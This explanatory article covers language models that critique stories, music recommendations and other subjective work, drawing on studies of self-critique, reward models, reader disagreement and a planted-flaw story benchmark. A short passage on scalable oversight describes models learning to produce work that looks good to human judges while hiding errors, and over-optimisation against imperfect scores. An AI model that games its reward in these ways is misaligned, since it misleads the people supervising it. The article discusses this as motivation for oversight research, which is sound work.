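# Using language models to find shortcomings in stories, music recommendations and other subjective work

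## What a critique is, and what changes when there is no correct answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. People mostly ask these models to make something, such as a summary, a piece of software, a short story or a list of songs, but they can also ask for comments on existing work. If a writer pastes in a story and asks what is wrong with it, the model may reply that the ending comes too fast or that a character's name changes halfway through.

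A *critique* is a comment that points out, in ordinary language, a shortcoming in a piece of work. The model that writes it is the *critic*, and a *self-critique* is a model's critique of its own output. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the underlying skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", but a critic can also critique a story written by a person.

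In *subjective tasks*, such as writing a story, composing a song or choosing a playlist, informed people can disagree about how good the result is, and no agreed test settles the matter. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that expert judges of creative writing reach a kappa of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Experts therefore often agree about creative writing, but not enough for one expert's verdict to be treated as the correct answer.

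### Critiques, scores, preferences and rewrites

A critique identifies a fault in a story without specifying how to fix it. A judge could instead give one story a score, such as 6 out of 10, pick the better of two stories, or rewrite a story. With a rewrite, the author has to work out what the original lacked.

The difference matters most to whoever has to act on the judgement. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, objects to earlier automatic judges of fiction because their scores and preferences do not explain why one story is better than another. Even a verdict that is certainly right can give little information. Programmers check software with *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Cao and He (2026) point out in *ExecuCritic* that such tests often reduce an entire program to a single pass or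 fail, and a bare "fail" does not show where the mistake is.

Critiques do not rank works. A careful reader may find five small faults in a fine novella and only one in a dull one. Some researchers therefore ask for a score as well. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a grading prompt that has a model write a detailed critique of a short story, then use it to give a score from 0 to 100.

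### The tasks around a critique

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI split criticism into separate tasks and trained models on all of them together. They mainly used topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a passage. In their example, the passage is a story about a quiet king who never seems to give orders, and it ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question is about the story's setting.

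| Task | What the model receives | What the model produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | An answer | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom |
| Find out whether a flaw exists | Question, answer | Yes or no | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A critique | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no | Yes |
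| Revise with a critique | Question, answer, critique | A new answer | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
| Revise without a critique | Question, answer | A new answer | The example has none |

The revision fixes only the fault named in the critique. A *revision* is a new version of the work, which a model can write with or without seeing a critique (Saunders and colleagues call it a "refinement"). Revisions written without a critique give researchers a baseline. If the model improves its summary just as much without the critique, the critique didn't help.

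OpenAI paid contractors, called labelers, to write and judge examples. Their instructions were to keep each critique to one issue and to be specific, which ruled out comments like "This answer could be better." Labelers also graded each issue's severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as bad as the one before.

For the two yes-or-no tasks the researchers did not settle for the bare word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could read off how strongly it leaned:

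score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. In the critique task, the researchers force the model to produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, so the existence of a critique is no evidence of a flaw. The first score shows whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score shows whether the resulting critique is worth keeping. Someone who asks a chatbot for the weaknesses of a good playlist has the same problem, usually without either score.

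A critique is *helpful* if a human judge accepts that it points to a legitimate shortcoming. This is a weaker standard than truth. Saunders and colleagues admit that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one, and that their labelers sometimes make mistakes.

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may be able to find flaws in its own work that it failed to avoid, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one. For example, criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story. They also give an example of the reverse, in which someone knows how to smile for a photograph but has trouble explaining why another person's smile looks false. Much of what people like in music or prose is probably just as hard to explain, so a critic that has to work in words will miss some of it.

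### Preference training, and why supervisors wanted critiques

Interest in critiques grew out of a problem with how developers train language models. A model trained only to continue text has had no training in which of two continuations people would prefer. Developers teach it this with a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

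In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert introduces the idea with two models that were each asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, and the other wrote looser verse with a joke about a three-second memory. No fact determines which poem is better, so the developer asks people which one they prefer and repeats the question over many pairs of outputs.

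The next step turns these choices into numbers. A *reward model* is a model that scores outputs so that developers can train another model to raise the score. The usual recipe, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, ties the scores to the choices as follows, where r(A) is the score of output A:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Readers should split evenly between two poems with equal scores, while a poem that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices. The developer then trains the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

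Reducing a labeler's judgment to one number loses much of the detail. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that number combines. Saunders and colleagues note that a labeler typically spends several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. A written critique would preserve more of what the labeler noticed, but according to Lambert, critiques are harder to collect and developers do not use them extensively in training.

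A more serious problem is that human judges miss some flaws. If a labeler skims a passage and prefers a summary that reads smoothly but contains an invented detail, training pushes the model towards writing smooth summaries with invented details. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) was motivated by the concern that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors that people systematically miss. When training against an imperfect score keeps raising the score while real quality falls, researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

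*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI output they could not evaluate well, or fast enough, alone. Definitions differ in emphasis, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The first problem can arise without the second. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of training a model to write fantasy novels. Any competent reader could judge the result, but would have to read an entire book for each judgement. The paper proposes training helpers for narrower tasks, such as parts of the evaluation that most educated people could do, and having the human judge use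 their help.

A critic is about the simplest helper of this sort. The scheme depends on the assumption, stated by Saunders and colleagues, that checking the help is easier than doing the original job. This is often true for a bug in a program, since confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. Likewise, a reader who is told that chapter 30 contradicts chapter 4 can check two pages instead of rereading the book. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, critiques helped labelers find flaws they had missed, and larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries.

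It is still unclear how widely the idea applies. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers splitting "fuzzy", hard-to-supervise tasks into parts that people can judge more easily, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether the existing proposals work for fuzzy research tasks.

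### When a test can settle the matter

In arithmetic, unlike in fiction, a program can check whether a critique is right. One of the practice tasks in Saunders and colleagues' study was to add two six-digit numbers. For 505579 + 900050, a model answered 1505629. The critique had to name a wrong digit and supply the right one. It said the sixth digit from the right should be 4, which is correct because the sum is 1405629. A program decided whether each arithmetic critique was helpful, so the researchers didn't need the human labelers who made that judgement for summaries.

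Luo and colleagues give an example that takes a little more reasoning. Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The model counted the price of both packs and arrived at 75 cents a razor. The same model, acting as critic, identified the second pack as free, which brings the price to 25 cents. Anyone can check that critique line by line, but the benchmark checks only whether the critic's final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" matches the known answer. A critic could reach the right verdict for a bad reason and still get credit, so an answer key does not by itself guarantee good critiques.

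With software, researchers can test a critique by its consequences, so nobody has to judge the critique itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a program, a critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise.

When the same procedure is applied to a story, the critic can comment and the writer can revise, but no test can mark the new version correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by lists of criteria, distinguishes two reasons for this in writing. Sometimes quality is a matter of opinion, and sometimes a piece has to meet many requirements at once, which a single right-or-wrong match cannot assess separately. A playlist has both problems. A program can add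 up the running times and confirm that no song appears twice, but somebody has to listen to judge the rest. Saunders and colleagues note that where labelers' preferences differ, there may be no output beyond criticism unless someone first specifies how to resolve the disagreements.

### Factual, craft and taste claims

Even so, parts of a critique of a story can be checked. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) includes a five-sentence story in which Doug and Molly walk in the park, find a stray dog and carry it home. They post an ad for the owner, never find them, and keep the dog. Critiques of this story can contain claims that need different kinds of evidence.

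A *factual claim* is one that a reader can check against the work. For example, "The story never explains why the couple keep the dog" is false, because the last sentence gives the reason. A *craft claim* rests on a convention of the form. "Nothing stands in the couple's way, so the story has no tension" assumes that a story needs an obstacle. Many writing teachers would agree, but the author of a bedtime story for a three-year-old might fairly answer that the convention does not apply. A *taste claim* rests on a person's preference, such as "I wish it were funnier." Another reader can disagree without being wrong.

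A single critique often mixes fact, convention and taste. For example, a critic might say that the last three sentences all begin with "They", which makes a tender little story sound like a police report. The count is factual and correct. The idea that writers should vary their sentence openings is a convention of craft. The dislike of the flat tone is taste, and some readers will find the flatness touching. A judge who marks the whole comment "helpful" or "unhelpful" is judging all three at once.

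Models produce such mixtures too. In an example from Stahl and colleagues, an ordinary prompt led a model to complain that it was unclear why the couple would post an ad if they ultimately decided to keep the dog. The complaint relies on a reasonable convention, that readers should be able to follow what characters do and why. But the critique fails because its factual part is wrong. The couple posted the ad first and kept the dog only when no owner turned up. One prompt in the same study encourages this mixing by listing possible faults that range from typos and grammar to changes of tone and "other writing preferences".

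*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses a grading prompt that tells the model to have no preferences about a story's ideas or themes, but "clear and well-developed taste" about the quality of the writing. This protects an author whose subject the grader might dislike. It does less for an author of plain prose whose grader prefers ornament, because the prompt still allows preferences about style.

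## Why a critique can help people who disagree about quality

An author who writes plain prose and a reader who likes ornament may never agree on whether a story is good. The same critique can still be useful to both of them, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.
2. The critic only proposes. The reader decides whether the fault is real and whether it matters.
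3. Two readers who go through the same list of critiques can see where they part.
4. Each reader can then rank the critiques by how much they care about them.

The argument starts from the assumption behind scalable oversight, that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Leike (2023), one of Saunders's co-authors, makes this claim in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. Leike admits exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

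The smartphone example also applies to claims about taste, because one shopper's choice doesn't settle the question for other shoppers. If a critic points out that the last paragraph of a story explains the theme, a reader can reread that paragraph without having to find the possible flaw themselves, and then decide whether it bothers them. Their answer holds only for them.

The critic doesn't have to share the reader's taste, or even know whether the story is good, because the reader decides which comments to accept. A reader who gets eight comments has to read them all, but can keep three and ignore the rest, which isn't possible with a single score of 6 out of 10. Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the mental work of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences, which is itself hard when a task is complex. Letting the reader decide works less well when a critique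 convinces readers of a fault they would never have felt, as a misleading critique of good work can.

### Finding where two readers part

A preference alone doesn't show what people disagree about. The New York Times ran a quiz that set passages by well-known authors against versions by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. According to the essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, 56 per cent of quiz takers preferred a passage from Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* and 44 per cent preferred Claude's version, which describes a man who writes letters with several meanings at once. The essay argues that none of the seven sentences in Claude's version justifies any other. A commenter who thought the passage was very good disagreed and traced a line of thought through it: a text can carry several meanings, clever people write that way on purpose, and they do it to survive. The two still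 disagree, but other readers can now reread the passage and judge whether its sentences justify one another.

Readers disagreed in a similar way in a pilot study reported in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (van Cranenburgh and Koolen, 2020). In the study, 48 readers were given fragments of about 250 words from eight Dutch novels, without the authors' names. They rated how literary each fragment was from 1 to 7 and could cite a phrase that had influenced their rating. In one fragment, a woman watching some children thinks, "I am Mrs Pacman." The line struck many readers. One cited it as a reason for giving a 6, because it was surprising, and another as a reason for giving a 1, because the style shifted so suddenly. A critic that flagged the line would have found something that mattered to both readers, although only one of them would call it a flaw.

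A critic can point out a story's shortcomings and let readers decide how much each one matters. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* argues that people share no hidden rubric for fiction, because the traits one reader wants often conflict with those another wants. It suggests rating stories on separate, specific dimensions and letting each reader choose the ones that matter to them. A list of critiques gives readers much the same choice, but its comments come from the particular story instead of a fixed set of dimensions.

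### How far readers of prose split

Readers can disagree about which of two stories is better almost as often as if they had chosen at random. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better one in each pair. The two stories in a pair came from different language models given the same premise. One was a "reasoning" model, trained to work through problems at length. Any two readers made the same overall choice 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80 per cent of pairs and another in 36.7 per cent.

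Careless reading could produce the same figure, but the study has some evidence against that. All seven readers agreed on three pairs in which one story was clearly better. They also compared each pair on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the qualities that matched a reader's overall choices differed from reader to reader. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, since a reader who has already picked a favourite may tick it for every quality. The readers also could not record a tie, so some of the disagreement probably comes from readers who had no preference between two similar stories.

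Training in writing can reverse a reader's preference. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. Both groups read short excerpts in the style of famous authors, some by trained writers and some by chatbots, without knowing which were which. The trained readers chose the chatbot's excerpt as the better writing about a quarter of the time, while the general readers chose it about 57 per cent of the time (odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, where 1 means no preference).

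The general readers barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, so as a group they preferred the chatbot's writing only slightly. The gap between the groups also depends on the text. When the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts to the human ones.

Ratings on the book site Goodreads show the split on a much larger scale. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 ratings and found that differences between books explain about 3.5 per cent of the variation and differences between readers about 30 per cent. The figure for readers measures how generous each person is across all the books they rate, not how much people disagree about a particular book. That disagreement is part of the remaining two-thirds, which also includes noise.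 Among experienced reviewers, the share due to the book roughly doubled, to 7.7 per cent.

A critic's list is most useful if readers see the same features in a text and weigh them differently. To test something close to this, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varies, and pictured each reader's opinion as a weighted sum:

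U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is a feature of the story, and each w is the weight one reader gives it. Two readers can see the same x's and still rank two stories in opposite orders because their w's differ. The researchers used a more flexible model than a plain sum to estimate what mattered to each reader. They found a group of mostly lay readers who cared more about readability and rich sentences, and a group of mostly experts who cared more about themes, varied rhetoric and shifts of feeling. However, the experts and lay readers had judged different stories, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the stories.

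Rosenbusch and Korthals speculate that readers may apply altogether different criteria, rather than just giving the same criteria different weights. They had a language model tag 26,699 reviews of fiction for comments such as being bored or confused. What a reviewer brought up depended more on the reviewer than on the book. For example, a review was about twice as likely to call a book addictive if the same person had called another book addictive, but only about 1.5 times as likely if somebody else had called the same book addictive.

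If so, a critic might point out faults that a reader doesn't recognise as faults. But reviews include only what people mention unprompted. Someone who never writes about dialogue may still agree, once a critic points to a line, that no one talks like that. A critic would then be more useful, because it could point out things the reader wouldn't have thought to look for. Reviewers in the study didn't see one another's complaints, so we can't tell from the results which is true.

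### Two readers and one story

A list of critiques can help readers even when they don't agree on a verdict. In an invented example, a critic points out four faults in a short story, and two readers rate each one from 0 (doesn't bother me) to 3 (serious).

| Critique | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| A character's name changes midway | 3 | 3 |
| The ending explains the theme | 0 | 3 |
| The opening is slow | 2 | 0 |
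| The dialogue is stilted | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

The author fixes the name and the dialogue. A's total falls from 6 to 2, and B's falls from 7 to 3. The story is now better by each reader's standards, although they still disagree about the ending.

The author has to ask B another question before cutting anything from the opening. A would like it to move faster, and B rated the slowness 0. On a scale that starts at 0, that rating could mean either that B doesn't mind a slow opening or that B enjoys it.

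The ending is harder. If the author removes the explanation, B's total drops to 0. But A relied on the explanation and now finds the ending obscure, a complaint that wasn't on the list. If A rates this new fault 3, A's total rises from 2 to 5.

| Version, after fixing name and dialogue | Reader A | Reader B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending explains the theme | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ending leaves the theme unexplained | 5 | 0 | 5 |

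Adding up the ratings doesn't settle the disagreement, since both versions total 5. If A had rated the obscure ending 2, the totals would be a reason to remove the explanation, but only if a point of annoyance counts the same for A as for B. The critiques have narrowed the disagreement from the whole story to its last paragraph, but the author still has to decide whom the story is for.

### The objection about differing preferences

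Saunders and colleagues list "assuming reconcilable preferences" among the limitations of their method, and say that critiques may not make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks. If reader A objects to one ending of a story and reader B objects to the other, a model trained to leave nothing to criticise might swing between the two endings, or settle on a bland one that neither reader dislikes much.

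They reply that a strong critic could make it easier to adapt a model to each person, because a labeler can rank the critiques they care about without having to come up with them all. In the example, B would rank the critique of the ending first, so a model writing for B would drop the explanation. A would rank the critique of the slow opening first, so a model writing for A would start the story faster and keep the explanation.

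The reply works well for a writing assistant with one user, or for a playlist that only one person will hear. It works less well for a novel, because a publisher usually sells the same text to A and B. The objection rules out a story that nobody could fault, but revisions can still make a story suit a chosen reader better, and some, such as correcting the name, suit both A and B.

Saunders and colleagues note that people sometimes disagree because one of them has missed something, such as a slur they don't recognise or a subtle implication. A critique that points it out could raise agreement. Suppose a third reader had skimmed the invented story and rated its consistency as perfect. Mentioning the name change would probably lead that reader to agree with A and B, without changing anyone's taste.

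### Do people agree more about critiques than about the work?

Saunders and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 75 per cent of the time, both when comparing critiques by helpfulness and when comparing answers. If critiques cleared up a lot of disagreement, one might expect people to agree more often about critiques than about the work itself.

What a figure of 75 per cent means depends on why people disagree. Suppose that one option in every pair really is better and that each labeler, working independently, picks it with probability p. Two labelers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

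p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

This gives p ≈ 0.85, so each labeler would be making a mistake about 15 per cent of the time. But agreement would also be 75 per cent if everyone agreed on half of the pairs and split evenly on the other half because those were purely matters of taste. More careful labelers would reduce disagreement only in the first situation. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which situation is closer to the truth.

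Developers can't avoid a dispute about quality by asking people to vote on critiques instead of answers, because votes on critiques are no more consistent than votes on answers. A pooled judgement that one critique is "more helpful" deserves about as much trust as a pooled judgement that one answer is better.

Disagreement about which of two critiques is more helpful does less harm to the case for showing critiques to individual readers. A and B disagree about how much the ending matters, and the author learns something from that disagreement. The case depends on each reader finding it easier to judge a critique than to find the fault, and an agreement rate doesn't measure that. It also depends on readers accepting some of the same faults as real, which they could do even if they disagreed about which critique was more helpful. A closer test would take people who disagree about a story, show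 them one critique at a time, and ask only whether it points to something that is really there.

The figure comes from summaries, where a labeler can check most claims against the passage. The students who compared pairs of stories agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time, and nobody measured whether they would have agreed more about critiques of those stories.

### Rating critiques when nobody knows the answer

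Philosophy offers a better test of whether people can judge a critique while disagreeing about the conclusion. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of 442 texts on what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. These questions have no answer key and no accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

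The researchers' central claim is that judging an argument is easier and less subjective than judging a conclusion. One of their examples is an argument that tries to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the statement about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since reporting a moral belief doesn't commit anyone to it. Another critique is that the "ought" comes from the premise that all her beliefs are true, because some of those beliefs are moral ones. The same raters scored this one 0.95, 1 and 1. A person could give these scores without having decided whether facts can ever imply duties.

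Instead of an answer key, the raters used a detailed rubric. It has them score each critique from 0 to 1 on several points:

- *Centrality* is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true.
- *Clarity* is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
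- *Dead weight* is the share that adds nothing to the argument.

Raters also score whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and give it an overall score. Multiplying centrality by strength estimates how much of the whole position the critique refutes. For example, if half the position depends on the claims a critique attacks, and the critique half refutes those claims, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raters often disagreed about how to divide credit between centrality and strength, so the researchers compare only the product.

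Raters first worked without seeing one another's scores. When their scores differed widely, they discussed the critique, and anyone who had overlooked something could add a revised rating and a note explaining why. The original rating stayed in the dataset. In one test on 52 critiques, the raters spent seven or eight hours in meetings and were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Their scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a combined measure before the discussion, and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards.

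Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different ideas of how much detail a critique must supply. Three remained large after discussion. In one, two groups of raters found each other's interpretation implausible. Another concerned an example meant to appeal to intuitions about whether a person born without legs is less free than a person whose government removed them at birth. The third concerned a proposal to move households to mix ethnic groups, and a critique based on people's right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the text had already accounted for this objection, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

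In the most encouraging case, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they still agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This directly supports the idea that people can agree about a critique's strength without agreeing with its conclusion, although it is only one case. The raters were also a handful of people working on the same project, and hours of discussion can lead people to agree for social reasons as well as good ones. Nobody rated the conclusions on the same scale, so the test can't show how much it helped to ask about the critique's strength instead.

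Some of this applies to fiction. An author may also have already accounted for a fault, for example by making the opening slow on purpose, and telling the critic what the author intends would avoid some arguments. Centrality applies too, since a weak ending usually does more damage than a weak sentence on page 3. Strength is harder to apply, because B's dislike of an explained ending isn't a claim that A could refute.

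### Can a model decide which critiques count?

Having people rate every critique is slow. Raters needed 5 to 15 minutes for even a short philosophical critique, so Cooper and colleagues tested how well models could predict their main rater's scores. One test uses pairs of critiques of the same text. A model gets no penalty for ordering a pair correctly, and a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores if it reverses them. Reversing two critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a penalty of only 0.02, while ranking a worthless critique above an excellent one can give a penalty of nearly 1.

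GPT-5, the best model in these 2025 tests, had an average loss of 0.080 per pair, a little less than half the 0.173 from random guessing. A second measure compares the scores themselves. On average, three other human raters differed from the main rater's first scores by 0.14 to 0.16, and GPT-5 differed by 0.20 to 0.21, so the human raters were still closer, but not by much. Part of the models' success may come from style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

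Models sometimes failed on simple cases. The human raters scored the critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs at or near 0, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

Predicting one rater's scores is also easier than representing a group of readers who disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes an automatic judge built from several language models, which were chosen for their match with earlier human ratings of stories. The seven students gave the reasoning models 55.2 per cent of their votes, but the automatic judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, partly, it seems, because it favoured short sentences. In one set of 20 pairs, the students slightly preferred the other stories, yet the judge chose the reasoning model's story 19 times.

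A judge like that could still help remove plainly false critiques. If it also decided which of the remaining critiques mattered, it would hide the differences the list was supposed to show. It would give the author of the invented story a single verdict on the ending, which either A or B would think was wrong.

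## Asking a model to critique a story, and checking what it says

A list of critiques saves a reader work only if most of the comments are true of the story. That depends on the model and the *prompt*, the written request sent to the model.

The person writing the prompt can ask openly for feedback or give the model categories to check, such as grammar, tone and the order of events. They can ask for every fault or only the main one. They can also tell the model that it may answer that the story has no faults. Otherwise, if the story is good, the model will probably exaggerate a small fault or invent one.

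Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, compared four prompts that differ in these ways:

| Prompt | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Open list | A bulleted list of feedback |
| List with categories | The same, covering fluency, coherence, clarity, style, missing material and material to cut |
| One sentence | One sentence about the most important problem |
| Spot the problem | One sentence describing the "one problem" in the text |

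All four prompts tell the model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if the story has no problems. The last prompt opens with "There is one problem in this text," which seems inconsistent with that instruction.

### Four tests of a critique

Rashkin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, judge a critic by four questions:

1. Is the feedback specific to this story, or would it fit almost any other?
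2. Would the story improve if the author followed it?
3. Does it name the story's biggest problem?
4. Does the critic praise the story only when the story deserves it?

A critique can pass one test and fail another. The mistaken complaint about Doug and Molly's ad is specific to their story, but following it wouldn't improve the story. A critique may also be right about a missing comma but leave out the fact that the last page is missing.

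The third test is the hardest to check because someone has to know what the biggest problem is. The researchers solved this by inserting one themselves.

### Planting flaws in short stories

They started with 326 very short stories from public collections, including everyday anecdotes and fables, and made three damaged copies of each. A program translated the first copy into German and back ten times. They swapped two neighbouring sentences in the second copy and deleted a random sentence from the third.

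In one story, a family on vacation in Italy wants a group photograph and asks a stranger to take it. The stranger agrees ("They obliged"), and the picture becomes the family's favourite of the trip. In the swapped copy, the picture is already the favourite before the stranger agrees. The deleted copy leaves out the request to the stranger, so "They" refers to nobody. The translated copy turns "They obliged" into "You hesitated."

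With the originals, this gave 1,304 stories. Eight models critiqued every story: two sizes each of Bloomz, Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Each model ran four prompts per story, once with no examples and once with two sample critiques, so the full dataset, StoryFeedback, holds 1,304 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 83,456 critiques.

People then rated 1,920 of these critiques, 240 from each model, with three raters per critique. Before seeing the model's critique, raters had to write their own feedback, which made it harder to skim the story. If the model had only called the story perfect, they said whether they agreed. Otherwise, they judged its suggestions. Finally, they saw the undamaged original and judged whether the critique matched the damage.

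The researchers turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. The bottom row shows agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Critic | Specific to the story | Improves the story | Names the biggest problem | Matches the planted flaw | Rater agrees the story is fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
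| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| *Rater agreement* | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Raters also answered two preliminary questions. They agreed almost completely on whether a critique praised the story or suggested changes (0.95). Alpha was only 0.49 on whether the text was feedback at all, mostly because nearly every answer was "yes", which leaves little room to agree by more than chance.

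Apart from Bloomz, the models wrote specific comments that were mostly worth following. They were worse at naming the biggest problem, though the scoring exaggerates this because even a good critique got 0 on that question if the rater saw no big problem in the story. The scores for damaged stories are more informative: 0.71 after translation, 0.62 after a swap and 0.55 after a deletion. Critics matched the planted flaw much more often in translated stories (0.58) than in those with a swap or deletion (0.38 and 0.37). A missing sentence is harder to notice than a garbled phrase because the critic has to work out what should be there.

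Raters agreed moderately on whether a suggestion would improve a story (0.40) but hardly at all on whether a story was already good enough (0.15). This is consistent with the case for critiques, which depends on people agreeing more about critiques than about the work itself. The comparison isn't clean, though, because raters answered the second question only about stories that a model had called perfect, and those may have been the borderline cases.

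### Which prompt worked best

| Prompt | Specific to the story | Improves the story | Names the biggest problem | Matches the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| List with categories | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One sentence | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spot the problem | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Rashkin and colleagues were surprised that models did worst when the prompt told them directly to find the problem. Part of the reason is that a list of comments passes the "biggest problem" test if any one of them identifies that problem. If a single comment has a 0.44 chance of doing so, two independent comments have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.44)² = 0.69, which is about what the open list scored. So the lists may have scored higher because they had more tries, and the story's author still has to work out which comment is the important one.

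By contrast, a list earns full marks on the "improves the story" score only if every suggestion on it is right. Lists scored higher on this measure too, so asking for several comments seems better.

Categories helped the models find the planted flaw but made their comments less specific. For a story in which a girl hesitates at a door and her brother jumps out at her, the critic went through the categories one by one and recommended "varying sentence structure for better flow and engagement", which would fit almost any story. Stahl and colleagues, who used the StoryFeedback ratings to train a critic, saw a similar trade-off with other models. The categories often raised the scores for naming the main problem, but a panel of model judges usually preferred the feedback from the open prompt.

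With the two sample critiques added, specificity fell from 0.85 to 0.80 and the "improves the story" score fell from 0.72 to 0.67. The researchers also noticed models repeating the sample comments instead of responding to the story.

A prompt can also ask for evidence. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) had models review longer stories on 14 criteria, with a separate request for each. For pacing, the model had to list the scenes that speed up or slow down time, argue whether each one works, and only then give a score. A writer can look up the scenes the model names, so false claims are easier to catch.

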